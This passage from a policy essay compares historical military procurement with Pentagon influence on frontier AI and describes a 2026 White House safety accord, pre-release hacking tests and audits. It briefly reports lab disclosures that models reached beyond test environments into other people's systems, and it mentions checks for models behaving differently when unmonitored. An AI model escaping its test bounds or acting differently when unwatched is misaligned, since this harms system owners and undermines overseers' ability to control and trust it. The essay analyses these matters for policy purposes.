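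Civilian customers wanted reliable transistors too, and the planar process became the basis for manufacturing integrated circuits. A later Minuteman used many of those circuits. In *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), the economist John Tilton estimated that defence and space buyers bought all American production of integrated circuits in 1962, and still bought 37 per cent in 1968. Over that period, the average price fell from $50 to $2.33. The government had bought the circuits when they were expensive, and ordinary companies could afford them once the price fell.

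### The Orange Book and the Perry memorandum

In August 1983 a Pentagon computer security centre at the National Security Agency published criteria, known as the Orange Book, for judging how well a computer protects secrets. Its ratings ran from D, for minimal protection, to A1. To earn the fairly modest C2 rating, a system had to identify each user and record what they did. For A1, the developer also had to describe the design in formal mathematical terms and prove that it was consistent with the security policy.

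The Orange Book succeeded as a standard. European governments drew on it for their own criteria, and it influenced the international Common Criteria that later replaced it. Microsoft had a version of Windows NT evaluated at C2 in 1995. The logins and activity records that C2 required were useful to almost any company, so it made sense to include them in an ordinary product.

Hardly anyone bought the most secure systems. Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, developed a system intended for an A1 rating and cancelled it in 1990, when it had a working version but few likely buyers. Steven Lipner, who had worked on it, later wrote a history, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015). Evaluations could take years, and by the time they finished, a faster computer with more features was usually on sale. Government offices often preferred the newer machine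 too, so the companies that had done the extra work got little reward.

By the 1990s, commercial buyers dominated the market for electronics. On 29 June 1994, Defense Secretary William Perry told his department to describe the performance it needed instead of dictating how suppliers should make things. If that wasn't practical, it should use commercial standards. Programmes could use a detailed military specification only as a last resort, and only with a waiver. Perry wanted access to better and cheaper commercial technology, and he accepted that the Pentagon would have to adapt to the market to get it.

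The change probably did some harm. In 2008 a Defense Science Board panel found that many weapons were failing operational tests because they were unreliable or hard to maintain. It partly blamed the loss of disciplined reliability work after the reforms. The safety standard behind the hazard grid survived, but its 2000 edition dropped the detailed tasks that contracts could call for, and the Pentagon restored them in 2012. Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days takes Perry's approach much further.

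### Frontier AI on the same conditions

Military requirements seem to spread when the military buys a large share of the product, keeps its requirements steady long enough, and asks for something that other customers also want. Three episodes are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest what to look for in AI.

| Condition | Minuteman parts | Orange Book's top ratings | Frontier AI |
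|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the market | Defence and space bought nearly all early integrated circuits | Too small to support the products | Under 1% of a leading lab's revenue on known figures |
| Stable requirements | Set by the missile's design for years | Stable, but evaluation was slower than product development | Standard testing methods only due in October 2026, with new models every few months |
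| Commercial use | Everyone wanted reliable parts | Few civilian buyers wanted formal proofs | Strong for some requirements, weak for others |

The military's small share of the frontier AI market makes its requirements less likely to reach the models everyone uses. Those requirements may be more stable than they seem, because they needn't mention a particular model. A requirement to resist hidden instructions in 999 documents out of 1,000, for example, would make sense for next year's model too. But the Pentagon would have to keep asking for it while secretaries and priorities changed, and the rules on vendors' restrictions alone changed considerably between 2025 and 2026.

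The last condition probably matters most, because it determines which requirements would spread. Businesses also want models that resist hidden instructions, don't invent facts and admit when a task has failed, so a lab that made these improvements for the Army would want to sell them to everyone. But few parents or hospitals want a model that explains how to hide a roadside bomb, so a lab that reduced refusals for soldiers would have good reason to keep that change out of its public model.

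On this reasoning, the Pentagon's useful demands would spread more readily than its harmful ones, but commercial value and safety aren't the same. Many customers will pay for better hacking ability, but very few might pay for a costly check of whether a model behaves differently when it detects no monitoring, just as few paid for an A1 rating. The lab could run that check only on the military version or skip it.

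A separate military version thus limits how far both the benefits and the harms of military requirements reach other users. But a lab may find two versions too expensive to maintain. A customer worth a fraction of 1 per cent of revenue may not get its own carefully trained model every three months, and the cheapest alternative would be a single model with different filters. If the Pentagon then insisted on changes that filters couldn't deliver, the lab would have to refuse, pay for a separate version, or change the model that everyone uses.

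### Safety requirements without a military buyer

Labs already run their own safety frameworks, and on September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia accepted a common set of promises by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond test environments, in some cases into other people's systems.

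The accord addresses alignment researchers' concerns more directly than NSPM-11, which never mentions alignment. Its signatories are to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models in training and in use, as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The accord also covers Anthropic, which the Pentagon has shut out, and Meta, which isn't among the Pentagon's eight classified suppliers. It applies to frontier models in general, so its commitments don't have to spread from a military version.

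Its weakness is enforcement. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The companies have since agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. But The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) points out that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish. A lab could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who hasn't examined anything yet. (The Pentagon's Emil Michael is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the dates, so the accord isn't wholly separate from the department.)

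The government also tests models before release. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, labs may give it access to their most capable models for up to 30 days beforehand. Participation is voluntary, and the tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the leading labs accepted the arrangement in August, but the public can't read it. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) asked the president to publish it.

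This testing is partly military, because the director of the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon, sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes, and proposes using government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and don't depend on AI labs for money. The Pentagon may therefore have more influence over public models as a tester than as a customer. Passing such a test would reveal little about reliability, though, because a model that poses no hacking threat can still leave a friendly patrol out of a summary.

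GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes a more civilian arrangement, in which the Commerce Department's AI centre leads evaluations of early models from those three companies.

### What only a military buyer could add

OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists resources that no private company can supply, including classified intelligence, secure computing and the government's expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence. These would greatly improve tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. But a government tester can provide them without buying the model, so they aren't an argument for military purchasing.

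As a buyer, the Pentagon can watch a model at work in a headquarters, with real officers, realistic deception and consequences for wrong answers. An auditor checking a lab's controls wouldn't learn how often a night shift notices a missing line in a report. Many of these lessons would apply only to military work. Others, such as how people come to trust a fluent summary, could also help hospitals and control rooms, but only if the Pentagon let the lab share them.

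A buyer can also refuse to pay. The accord has no penalty for a late or superficial audit, but the Pentagon could make its contracts conditional on a finished audit that covers the public model as well as the military version. Like the Banks–Gillibrand bill, this would use a purchase to get information about a company's wider practice. The audit would apply to the public model directly, so the benefit would not depend on methods or engineers moving over from military work. A lab that disliked the condition could turn down the contract and, on the known figures, give up about a day's revenue.
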